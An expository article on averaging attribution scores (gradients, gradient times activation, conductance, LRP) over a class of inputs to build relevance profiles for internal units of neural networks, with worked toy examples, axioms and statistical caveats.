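# Averaging attributions over a class to find the units that categories share in a neural network

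## Units, classes and attribution for a single input

A neural network that classifies images computes its answer in stages, each made up of internal units. An attribution method gives each unit a number for how much that unit mattered to one output on one input. Averaging these numbers over many examples of a class, such as all the pandas in a test set, produces a profile of the class. Comparing profiles may show which units matter to a single class and which matter to several.

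The methods began as ways to score pixels. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) traces the gradient method to Simonyan and colleagues in 2013 and layer-wise relevance propagation to Bach and colleagues in 2015. The same calculations also score any unit between the pixels and the output. Other formulas come from pruning, which means deleting units to make a network smaller. Engineers needed to estimate, with little computation, how much each deletion would harm the network's performance.

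### Layers, logits and probabilities

Each layer of a classifier takes in the numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones. Within a layer, a unit (or neuron) multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and sends the sum through a nonlinear function $g$. In the notation of Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, unit $i$ of layer $l$ computes

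$$h_i^l = W_i^l \cdot a^{l-1} + b_i^l, \qquad a_i^l = g(h_i^l),$$

and the result $a_i^l$ is the unit's activation. A widely used $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative sum into zero. Training fixes the weights and biases. After that only the activations change from one input to the next.

The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

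$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The probability of "panda" can therefore rise because the panda logit went up or because another class's logit went down.

Attribution requires choosing a target output, the number to explain. It may be a class's logit, its probability, or a difference between two classes. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) explains the logit of the class that an image network ranked first. In a language model, every possible next word has its own logit, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between the logits of a singular and a plural verb form.

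### Why a channel counts as one unit

Image networks usually contain convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Its output is a map of activations, called a channel or feature map. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so each entry of the map measures the same pattern at a different place.

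A channel is scored as a whole because its filter looks for the same pattern at every position. A filter that detects whiskers should get one score whether the cat is on the left or the right of the picture. Scoring each position separately in a 56 by 56 map would give 3,136 scores for one pattern. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) make the same simplification, ignoring position and using the channel to represent what the network has detected. "Unit" therefore means either a single neuron in an ordinary layer or a whole channel with its positions pooled.

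Dhamdhere and colleagues pool the scores of all the neurons in a filter by adding them, while Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, average them. Within one layer, where all maps have the same size, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor.

Combining a channel's effects across positions into one score loses some information. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed channel scores in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 50,000 validation images. In the early layers, channels that pushed the output strongly up at some positions also tended to push it strongly down at others, so a net score near zero can result from two large effects that cancel. This correlation weakened in later layers.

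### Ablation and its cost

The most direct way to find out what a unit does on a given input is to ablate it. Ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its mean over a set of inputs, then recomputes the later layers and measures the change in the target output. Let $F$ be the target output and $a_j$ the activation of unit $j$. The effect of zeroing is $F(a_j) - F(a_j = 0)$ for the same input. A positive value means that the unit raised the output. Zeroing is simpler than using the mean, but, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, it may put the network into a state that no real input produces.

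Ablation needs a separate run of the network for every unit. Molchanov and colleagues count 4,224 convolutional feature maps in VGG-16, an image classifier used in many of these experiments, and Evci puts the number of units in the older AlexNet at almost 300,000. Repeating these runs for thousands of images takes a lot of computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, computes the derivative of $F$ with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Most local scores that take little computation are based on those derivatives.

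### Five local scores

The simplest score is the gradient itself,

$$g_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j},$$

the rate at which the target output changes when the unit's activation rises slightly. It measures sensitivity. A unit with an activation of 0.01 and a unit with an activation of 100 can have the same gradient, although removing the second would probably matter far more.

Gradient times activation, $a_j g_j$, takes the size of the activation into account. Molchanov and colleagues derived it from a Taylor series, the standard way of approximating a function from its slope at a point. Applied to the target output, the expansion reads

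$$F(a_j = 0) = F(a_j) - a_j g_j + R,$$

where $R$ is a remainder that depends on how the slope changes between $a_j$ and zero. Dropping $R$ and rearranging gives $F(a_j) - F(a_j=0) \approx a_j g_j$. The product is thus a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the unit. Molchanov and colleagues applied it to the training loss and took the absolute value, since they wanted to know only how much a deletion would disturb the network. For attribution the sign is worth keeping. A ReLU activation is never negative, but as Melander and colleagues stress, a strongly active unit may still be holding the output down, and the sign of the product brings this out.

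Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the neglected remainder in language models, for the general case of changing an activation by some amount $\delta$. They found that most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responded to the change. The curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In a network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, and the error comes instead from later ReLUs that switch on or off as the activation goes from $a_j$ to zero.

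The third score replaces the activation by its deviation from the mean:

$$(a_j - \bar a_j)\, g_j,$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the unit's mean activation over a reference set of inputs. This estimates the effect of setting the unit to its mean. Evci's reason for preferring the mean is easy to see with a unit whose activation is 5 on every image. Zeroing it could do real damage. Yet the unit tells the network nothing about which image it has received, and an engineer could delete it without loss by adding its constant contribution to the biases of the next layer. The deviation score is zero for such a unit, as it should be. (Evci's own version uses the sum before the nonlinearity and, again, absolute changes in the loss.) *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives conditions under which the mean is the best constant to put in a unit's place: the loss has about the same curvature on all examples,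 and the gradients at the unit average to zero.

Both products rely on the slope at one point. Where the slope is close to zero, the product is small however much the activation matters, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that feeds an output with a ceiling of 1. Once the unit has driven the output to the ceiling, a small change in the unit has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Gradient times activation is then zero too, even though the unit produced the whole output.

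Their remedy is conductance. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, for instance a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, through the intermediate inputs $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Along the way the unit's activation changes, and so does the gradient. Conductance multiplies each small change in the activation by the gradient at that moment and adds up the results. In an equivalent form that Arora and colleagues set out, it is

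$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)} \frac{d\,a_j(x(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

For the output with the ceiling, the path includes the part where the output is still rising, so the unit receives its full score of 1. Conductance also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in the target output between the real input and the baseline.

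Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes a different route. It treats the target output as a quantity to share out, and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Achtibat and colleagues give the basic rule. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the contributions to $j$ sum to $z_j$. Unit $i$ then receives from each later unit a share of that unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what it contributed:

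$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j .$$

Under this rule, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In practice, LRP is a family of rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises researchers to justify the rule they pick for each layer. The shares can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because $z_j$ is then close to zero.

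The method is still used to score hidden units. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) describes a network that makes predictions for different cell types from stretches of DNA. The method propagates relevance from the output for one cell type back to a convolutional layer, which gives each channel a score for that cell type on that stretch. Arora and colleagues use a closely related method, RelP, which multiplies the activation by the gradient of a modified network whose nonlinear parts are held fixed at their values for the current input. RelP needs a single backward pass.

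### The same unit on two inputs

A very small network is enough to show how far these scores depend on the input. Let units A and B have activations $a$ and $b$. They feed two later units without biases,

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad D = \mathrm{ReLU}(a),$$

and the logit of the class is $F = 3C - D$. Suppose that A has a mean activation of 2 over the reference set, and that the baseline input gives zero activation everywhere.

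On the first image, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so $C = 2$, $D = 3$ and $F = 6 - 3 = 3$. A small rise in $a$ raises both C and D by the same amount, so the logit rises at a rate of $3 - 1 = 2$. On the second image, $a$ is again 3, but $b = 4$. Since $a - b$ is negative, $C = 0$, $D = 3$ and $F = 0 - 3 = -3$. A small rise in $a$ leaves C at zero and raises only D, so the logit falls at a rate of 1.

| Quantity for unit A | First image | Second image |
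|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | −3 |
| Gradient times deviation from the mean | 2 | −1 |
| Conductance | 6 | −3 |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −3 |
| Exact effect of zeroing | 3 | −3 |
| Exact effect of setting to the mean | 2 | −1 |

Unit A has the same weights and activation on both images, but it counts for the class on the first and against it on the second. The whole difference comes from B, which determines whether C is active. An inactive ReLU like C has no first-order effect on what follows, and *An Educated Guess* (2026) uses this fact to decide which units get credit during training. The gradient excludes every path through an inactive unit, and which paths are active depends on the input.

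The first column also contains an error in the linear estimate. Gradient times activation predicts that zeroing A will lower the logit by 6, but it actually falls by 3. The estimate extends the slope of 2 down to zero, but C shuts off once $a$ falls below 1, and lowering $a$ further raises the logit. Conductance and LRP agree with gradient times activation here because the network has no biases and the baseline is zero. With biases, the three methods generally give different values.

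Large networks behave the same way. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, with the remote-control class as the target, two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, with "laptop" as the target, the signs were nearly reversed. The target changed along with the image, so the example does not separate their effects as the toy network does, but it confirms that activation alone would not have revealed the difference.

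Such scores can be quite informative for a single image. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and, for each one, removed the filters with the highest conductance from a network with 5,484 filters. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the predicted class, and only three images needed more than ten removals. This is good evidence that those filters mattered for those images. But each score belongs to one image, so the results leave open whether the same filters matter across a class. The filters that matter most for one photograph of a panda may not be the ones that matter most for another, where the animal may be half out of view or the background different.

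## What the class average measures and why it is taken

A claim about pandas in general needs scores from many photographs. The simplest summary is the mean. Let $s_j(x)$ be any of the local scores of unit $j$ on example $x$. Over $n$ examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of class $c$, the mean is

$$r_{cj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_j(x_i).$$

These means, one for each unit of a layer, form the class relevance profile. Stacking the profiles of all classes gives the relevance matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each unit.

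Averaging makes more sense for units than for pixels because a unit computes the same function of every image. The same pixel may fall on an ear in one photograph and on bamboo in the next, so its mean score mixes unrelated things. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* and supported it with ablation experiments. They also named the averaged gradient "distributional influence" and proved that it is the only measure that satisfies a certain set of axioms.

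### Distributional influence and its special cases

Distributional influence depends on three choices: the layer whose units to score, the target output $F$, and a probability distribution $P$ over inputs. The influence of unit $j$ is the gradient averaged over $P$:

$$\chi_j(F, P) = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{x} P(x)\, dx .$$

If $P$ puts all its probability on one image, the integral reduces to the gradient for that image. If $P$ is the distribution of panda images, the influences of all the units in the layer make up the gradient version of the panda profile. If $P$ covers the whole dataset, the result picks out units that influence the target regardless of class.

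$P$ need not describe real images. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that two older methods fit the same formula. If $P$ is random noise around a single input, the formula gives SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly disturbed copies of that input. If $P$ is uniform along the straight line from a baseline to the input, the formula gives the averaged gradient used in integrated gradients, a method that attributes an output to input features. Conductance extends integrated gradients to internal units.

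### A small rise on every example

The average gradient has an exact meaning. Add the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to unit $j$'s activation on every example of the class, and let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the mean output that results:

$$M(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(x_i;\ a_j(x_i) + \varepsilon\big).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$M'(0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{x_i}.$$

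The average gradient is the rate at which the class's mean output changes when the unit's activation rises by the same small amount on every example. For a channel, summing the gradients over all positions corresponds to raising the whole map by the same small amount.

We can check this arithmetic on the toy network from the previous section, with its two images as the class. Unit A has gradients of 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Raising its activation from 3 to 3.1 on both images changes the logits from 3 and −3 to 3.2 and −3.1. The mean logit rises from 0 to 0.05, which equals the average gradient, 0.5, times the increase in activation, 0.1.

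Economists call the same quantity an average partial effect. *Incremental Causal Effects* (Rothenhäusler and Yu, 2019) gives the example of how a slight rise in taxes across a whole population affects private spending. Everyone starts from the tax they already pay. *Local causal effects with continuous exposures* (2023) instead examines the effect of setting everyone to one common level and then shifting that level. The two procedures can give different results. Suppose a unit affects the output only through $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3)$, where $a$ is its activation, and $a$ is 0 on one example and 4 on another. The gradients are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. Setting both activations to their mean of 2 would make both gradients zero. A class average keeps each example's own activation, so it describes the unit at the levels the class actually produces.

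Much of Rothenhäusler and Yu's work concerns the assumptions needed to estimate such an effect from observational data, where people with high and low exposure may differ in other ways. This difficulty doesn't arise in a network, because backpropagation gives the derivative for every example directly.

### From scaling a unit to removing it

Gradient times activation measures how the output responds to a proportional change in a unit's activation, rather than a fixed one. If the activation becomes $(1+\varepsilon)\,a_j$, the output changes at the rate $a_j\, \partial F/\partial a_j$. The class average is the rate at which the mean output changes when the unit's activation grows by the same small percentage on every example. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, build this proportional change into the network by multiplying each unit's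 output by a "gate" fixed at 1 and taking the derivative with respect to the gate. An inactive unit scores zero because a percentage change leaves its activation at zero. The plain gradient can give that unit a nonzero score, because it measures how the output would change if the unit became slightly active.

The link with ablation comes from averaging the Taylor expansion over the class. With $R(x_i)$ for the remainder on example $x_i$,

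$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[F(x_i) - F(x_i;\ a_j = 0)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_j(x_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{x_i} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(x_i).$$

The left side is the average effect of zeroing the unit, and the first term on the right is the unit's entry in the profile. Treating the entry as an ablation effect assumes that the effect of a one per cent change in the unit scales linearly to a change of 100 per cent. The same derivation with deviations from the mean estimates the average effect of setting the unit to its mean.

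Averaging over more examples doesn't remove the remainder, which is the difference between a unit's score and the exact effect of zeroing it. In a smooth network, the remainder is roughly half the squared activation times the second derivative of the output. It averages to zero only if the errors cancel across examples. In the toy network, unit A's scores of 6 and −3 average 1.5, while the exact effects of zeroing it, 3 and −3, average 0. This gap of 1.5 would remain with a thousand images like these two.

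The estimate's accuracy depends on the network. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues removed each filter in turn from three ImageNet classifiers and measured the change in loss over a few thousand images. When filters from all layers were ranked together, their first-order score had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the measurements. Within a single layer, where a profile is used to compare units, the average correlation was 0.97 for VGG11, 0.87 for ResNet-101 and 0.85 for DenseNet-201. These figures concern squared changes in the loss over all classes, so they support the signed profile of one class only indirectly.

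Estimates for language models can be much worse. Zhang and Wang replaced the activations of components with those from another input. For the five components with the largest true effects, the first-order error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and the task. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between first-order estimates and measured effects for the outputs of the ordinary neuron layers in GPT-2 Large. Its method, also called RelP, uses a modified gradient and reached 0.956. An average of such poor first-order estimates is still an exact average rate of change, but it doesn't predict what deletion would do.

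Adding the second-order term cut the error from 7.4 to 0.6 per cent on one task in Zhang and Wang's tests, but raised it from 22 to 47 per cent on another, where the changes in activation were too large for a single correction. In a ReLU network, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the term adds nothing. Actually zeroing the highest-scoring units is a safer check there, and it needs far fewer runs than zeroing every unit.

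Even without curvature, a whole-dataset average can fail when the target is the training loss. Training ideally ends at weights where no small change lowers the average loss. Scaling up a ReLU unit by one per cent is the same as scaling up its incoming weights and bias by one per cent, so it has almost no effect on the average loss. Gradient times activation therefore averages to about zero for every unit, however important. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues noticed that expected gradients tend to zero, and their score squares the gradient terms before averaging. The average logit of a single class avoids this problem because training doesn't bring it to a point where small changes have no effect.

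### How many examples the average needs

The pandas in a test set are usually a sample, and the profile estimates what an average over all such pictures would give. If the local scores are independent draws with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, their mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the standard error of the class average. Reducing the standard error to a fraction $r$ of the mean takes $(v/r)^2$ examples, where $v$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

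*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for connections between components of GPT-2 small, a language model. $v$ was often close to 0.5 with exact interventions and often above 1 with gradient estimates. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the mean requires 25 examples when $v$ is 0.5, 100 when it is 1, and 400 when it is 2. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images per class, which gives a standard error of 14 per cent of the mean when $v$ is 1. A unit whose scores average close to zero has a very large $v$, and even the sign of its entry may be uncertain.

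Small errors in the means can change a list of important units considerably. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and repeated the search for important connections on each. Across three language models and three tasks, the overlap between two of the resulting sets averaged 0.56, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no connections in common. Part of the instability comes from the cutoff, since a connection just above it in one sample may fall just below it in the next. The researchers recommend routinely reporting how stable the results are under resampling. For a class profile, the equivalent is to resample the images and record how often each unit stays on the list.

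### Three axioms and a uniqueness proof

One could use a summary other than the mean, or a score other than the gradient. Leino and colleagues defend averaging gradients with an argument in the style of cooperative game theory, which derives formulas for dividing a group's gains from conditions that a fair division should meet. They begin with the inputs $x_i$ of a function $F$ and impose three axioms on the influence measure $\chi_i(F, P)$.

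*Linear agreement* means that the influence of an input to a linear function is its coefficient. If $F(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, then $\chi_i(F, P) = \alpha_i$.

*Distributional marginality* requires that $x_i$ have the same influence on two functions if their partial derivatives with respect to $x_i$ are equal at every point that $P$ can produce (strictly, with probability one).

*Distribution linearity* means that if $P$ is a mixture of other distributions, the influence under $P$ is the weighted average of the influences under each, with the same weights as the mixture.

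The proof that only the average gradient meets all three has three steps.

1. Pick any point $u$ and let $P_u$ be the distribution that always produces $u$. Write $d$ for the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at $u$, and define a new function $L(x) = d\,x_i$. It is linear, so by linear agreement $\chi_i(L, P_u) = d$.

2. At $u$, the functions $F$ and $L$ have the same partial derivative with respect to $x_i$, namely $d$. Since $P_u$ produces no other point, distributional marginality applies, and $\chi_i(F, P_u) = d$ as well. This settles the influence for every single input.

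3. Any distribution $P$ is a mixture of such one-point distributions, in which $P_u$ has weight $P(u)$. By distribution linearity,

$$\chi_i(F, P) = \int P(u)\, \chi_i(F, P_u)\, du = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{u} P(u)\, du .$$

The converse follows directly because the gradient of a linear function equals its coefficients everywhere, functions with equal gradients have equal average gradients, and an integral over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the integrals over each distribution.

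The theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms. Checking other summaries against them makes clear which axiom excludes which rival:

| Measure | Linear agreement | Distributional marginality | Distribution linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average gradient times activation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean effect of zeroing | No | No | Yes |
| Median gradient | Yes | Yes | No |

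### Linear agreement favours sensitivity over contribution

Consider $F = 5x_1 + x_2$ on data where $x_1$ is always zero. Linear agreement gives $x_1$ an influence of 5, although it has never contributed anything to an output. This is reasonable if influence means sensitivity. Someone who wants to know what produced the outputs would sooner require that an input's score in a linear function be its coefficient times its mean value, $\alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}_P[x_i]$. With that condition in place of linear agreement, the same three steps lead to

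$$\int x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, P(x)\, dx,$$

which is averaged gradient times activation. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer one score to the other. The preference is already in the first axiom.

Linear agreement also makes the measure depend on each unit's scale. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but halves the unit's gradient. Gradient times activation stays the same. Comparing one unit's influence on two classes is still sound, since both values halve. Ranking the units of a layer by average gradient is riskier, because part of the ranking may reflect only scale.

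### Distributional marginality and behaviour away from the data

Leino and colleagues motivate distributional marginality by the fact that a network's behaviour far from its data is unpredictable. The axiom excludes zeroing, which can push the network into states that no real image produces. But an influence measure that satisfies the axiom can still depend on how the network behaves in such states. Suppose that two units always have the same activation on real images. A network that outputs $a_1$ and one that outputs $a_2$ then give identical results for every real image, yet the influence of the first unit is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. This is because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one unit while all the others stay fixed, and real images may never produce that change, however small.

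Marginality also has an awkward consequence in the example that Dhamdhere and colleagues gave, where a unit drives an output to its ceiling. The unit's influence there must be zero. Leino and colleagues reply that such objections presuppose completeness, the adding-up property of conductance, which a measure of sensitivity need not satisfy. They add that even in game theory, some respectable measures of a player's power violate completeness.

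The reply is fair under the definition, because a slight rise in the unit has no effect at the ceiling. But the example is troubling even if we don't require completeness, because a researcher who ranks units by average gradient to find those behind a class's high scores would miss the one unit responsible.

### Distribution linearity and the weighted sum

Suppose that a class consists of parts with shares $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ and distributions $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ Distribution linearity then requires

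$$\chi_j(F, P) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \chi_j(F, P_k).$$

The profile of a population is the weighted sum of the profiles of its parts. Leino and colleagues justify this axiom by saying that rare regions of the input space should count for less than common ones. The axiom is much stronger than this reason requires, because it makes each part's weight exactly proportional to its frequency and allows parts with opposite signs to cancel. If a unit's gradient is 2 on 60 per cent of a class and −1 on the rest, the average is 0.8, a value that occurs on no example. The median is 2, which is correct for the majority but does not reflect the other 40 per cent.

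The median satisfies the other two axioms, so only distribution linearity rules it out. The choice of summary can matter a good deal. In a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the important connections found by several methods against a common reference set. Changing only the aggregation, from a sum to a median, reduced the overlap with the reference from 0.57 to 0.09 on a task about comparing years, and from 1.00 to 0.84 on subject–verb agreement. On a third task, the median agreed with the reference better than the sum did. These results don't favour either summary, but they make it hard to treat the mean as a neutral default. The mean's advantage, derived above, is that it describes the effect of a change on the mean output, which the median does not.

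### Extending the result to internal units

The proof so far covers inputs. To reach internal units, Leino and colleagues cut the network at a layer, so that one function computes the activations from the image and another computes the target from the activations. They add two axioms. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on where the network is cut, as long as the unit computes the same thing and the output depends on it in the same way. Preprocessing requires that a unit that exactly reproduces an input have the same influence as that input.

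The proof treats the chosen unit as an extra input alongside the image, so the formula for inputs applies to it. The preprocessing axiom then extends the result to the unit inside the network, and slice invariance makes it hold for any other cut. Averaging the gradient over images is the same as averaging it over the activations they produce. The extension keeps every assumption of the original, including the sensitivity to scale, which matters more here because training sets a unit's scale arbitrarily.

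### When averaging adds nothing

In most image classifiers the last hidden layer feeds the logits through a weighted sum, a linear readout:

$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j} = w_{cj}.$$

The gradient is the same weight on every image, so its average over pandas equals its average over the whole dataset and its value on any single picture. The gradient profile is a row of the weight matrix, which can be read without running the network. For a difference between two logits, the gradient is $w_{cj} - w_{dj}$, which is also the same on every image. The average of gradient times activation is the weight times the unit's mean activation, so it depends on the data only through that mean. In this layer it equals the mean ablation effect exactly, because the remainder is zero.

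A nonlinear target changes this. If the target is the probability $p_c$, the gradient for a unit in the same layer is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j} = p_c\Big(w_{cj} - \sum_k p_k\, w_{kj}\Big),$$

which varies with the probabilities that the network gives to each image. With only two classes the expression reduces to $p_1(1-p_1)(w_{1j} - w_{2j})$. The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is common to all units, so averaging rescales the whole profile and leaves the order of the units as it was. With three or more classes the order can change too, because the sum over $k$ depends on which other classes have appreciable probability on each image.

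Nonlinear layers above the unit have a similar effect, even when the target is a logit. Let unit $j$ feed a layer of ReLU units through weights $v_{kj}$, and let those units feed the logit through weights $u_k$. On a given image only the active ReLUs pass the gradient on. Averaged over a class, the gradient is

$$\sum_k q_k\, u_k\, v_{kj},$$

where $q_k$ is the fraction of the class's images on which later unit $k$ is active. In the toy network, C is active on one of the two images and D on both, so unit A's average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, as before. The weights are the same for every class, and the examples enter only through the $q_k$. For a fixed target, two classes can therefore have different gradient profiles only if they switch on the later units at different rates. The experiments of Leino and colleagues on the first fully connected layer of VGG16 fall under this case,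 since another layer of ReLUs lies between those units and the logits. With several ReLU layers in between, the formula keeps its form, but the sum runs over whole paths from the unit to the logit, and each path's weight is the fraction of images on which every unit along it is active.

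## How the choice of score and output changes the profile

A class profile inherits the properties of the local score that it averages. In 2018 two groups disagreed about whether those properties should include completeness, the adding-up property of conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues required it, while Leino and colleagues saw no need for it and averaged plain gradients.

Averaging preserves completeness. If the conductances of a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ on every panda image, the entries of the panda profile add up to the mean of that difference. We can then read each entry as the unit's portion of that mean. The entries of an average-gradient profile need not add up to it.

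### Three networks with one hidden unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues supported their argument with tiny networks in which an input $x$ feeds a single unit $y$, and the baseline is $x = 0$. Since the layer has only one unit, completeness requires that unit's score to equal the whole change in the output.

The saturation example is the familiar one of an output with a ceiling: $y = 2x$, and the output is $\min(y, 1)$.

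In the overshoot example $y = x$, and the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$, which stays at zero until $y$ passes 1. At $x = 1.1$ the output is only 0.1. The gradient there is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.1, eleven times too much, because it extends the slope back through a stretch where the unit had no effect. (The paper puts the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is in fact zero. The example works just above it. The paper also prints the ceiling in the saturation example as a maximum.)

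In the sign example, the output is $y = -x$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is $+1$.

| Example | Change in output | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overshoot, $x = 1.1$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Sign, $x = 1$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

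Dhamdhere and colleagues called Leino and colleagues' rival measure "internal influence" and computed it as the mean gradient along the straight line from the baseline to one input. Distributional influence includes this case, but Leino and colleagues' class profiles average the gradient over real images of a class. The two averages can differ a lot. In the saturation example, the path average is 0.5 because half of the path lies below the ceiling, while an average over real images that all reach the ceiling would be zero. The tests of internal influence therefore do not test a class average.

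In their reply, Leino and colleagues distinguished influence, which is how sensitive the output is to a unit, from attribution, which is how much of the output belongs to that unit. As a measure of influence, $+1$ is the right answer in the sign example because raising $y$ raises the output. They also objected to baselines because a path from a black image passes through inputs unlike any the network was trained on. But they expected both kinds of measure to be useful.

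*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The paper proves that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such scores can do no better than random guessing at telling how the output responds to changes near the input. Two models can share the same scores and respond in opposite ways. The theorem covers the worst case and concerns input features, but the saturation example shows the same problem for a hidden unit, whose conductance is 1 even though a small rise in its activation doesn't change the output. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable by definition.

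Completeness also does not guarantee agreement with ablation once a layer has several units, because it fixes only the total of the attributions and not how that total is divided among the units. On the first image of the toy network, unit A has a conductance of 6 and unit B has −3, which add up to the logit of 3, but zeroing A lowers the logit by only 3.

### Correlation with single-filter ablation

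Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores with ablation. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched each one off separately, and recorded the drop in the logit of the top predicted class. They repeated the process for the other scores. A second experiment used 100 sentences and a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. These are the Pearson correlations between each score and the ablation effects:

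| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation alone predicts almost nothing. Internal influence correlates negatively, according to Dhamdhere and colleagues, because it leaves out factors that can reverse the sign. In the sentiment model, one of these factors, the numbers that encode the words, is mostly negative.

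Gradient times activation does better than conductance in this test, but the test favours it, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. The test switches off one filter and leaves the rest alone, and gradient times activation estimates the effect of exactly that change. The test also misses units that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is $\min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$ and both activations are 1. Zeroing either unit leaves the output at 1, so both ablation effects are zero, and so are both gradient-times-activation products. Conductance gives each unit 0.5, which would count as an error in the test even though zeroing both units removes the whole output.

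Removing units in groups is a fairer test. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used a network that recognises handwritten digits and reset the 10 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.7 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference in activation. The errors in the first layer were also close. Conductance took about 1,083 seconds with 100 steps along the path, while the product took 14, which matters when averaging over thousands of images. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against relying on the product in general, because it fails under saturation.

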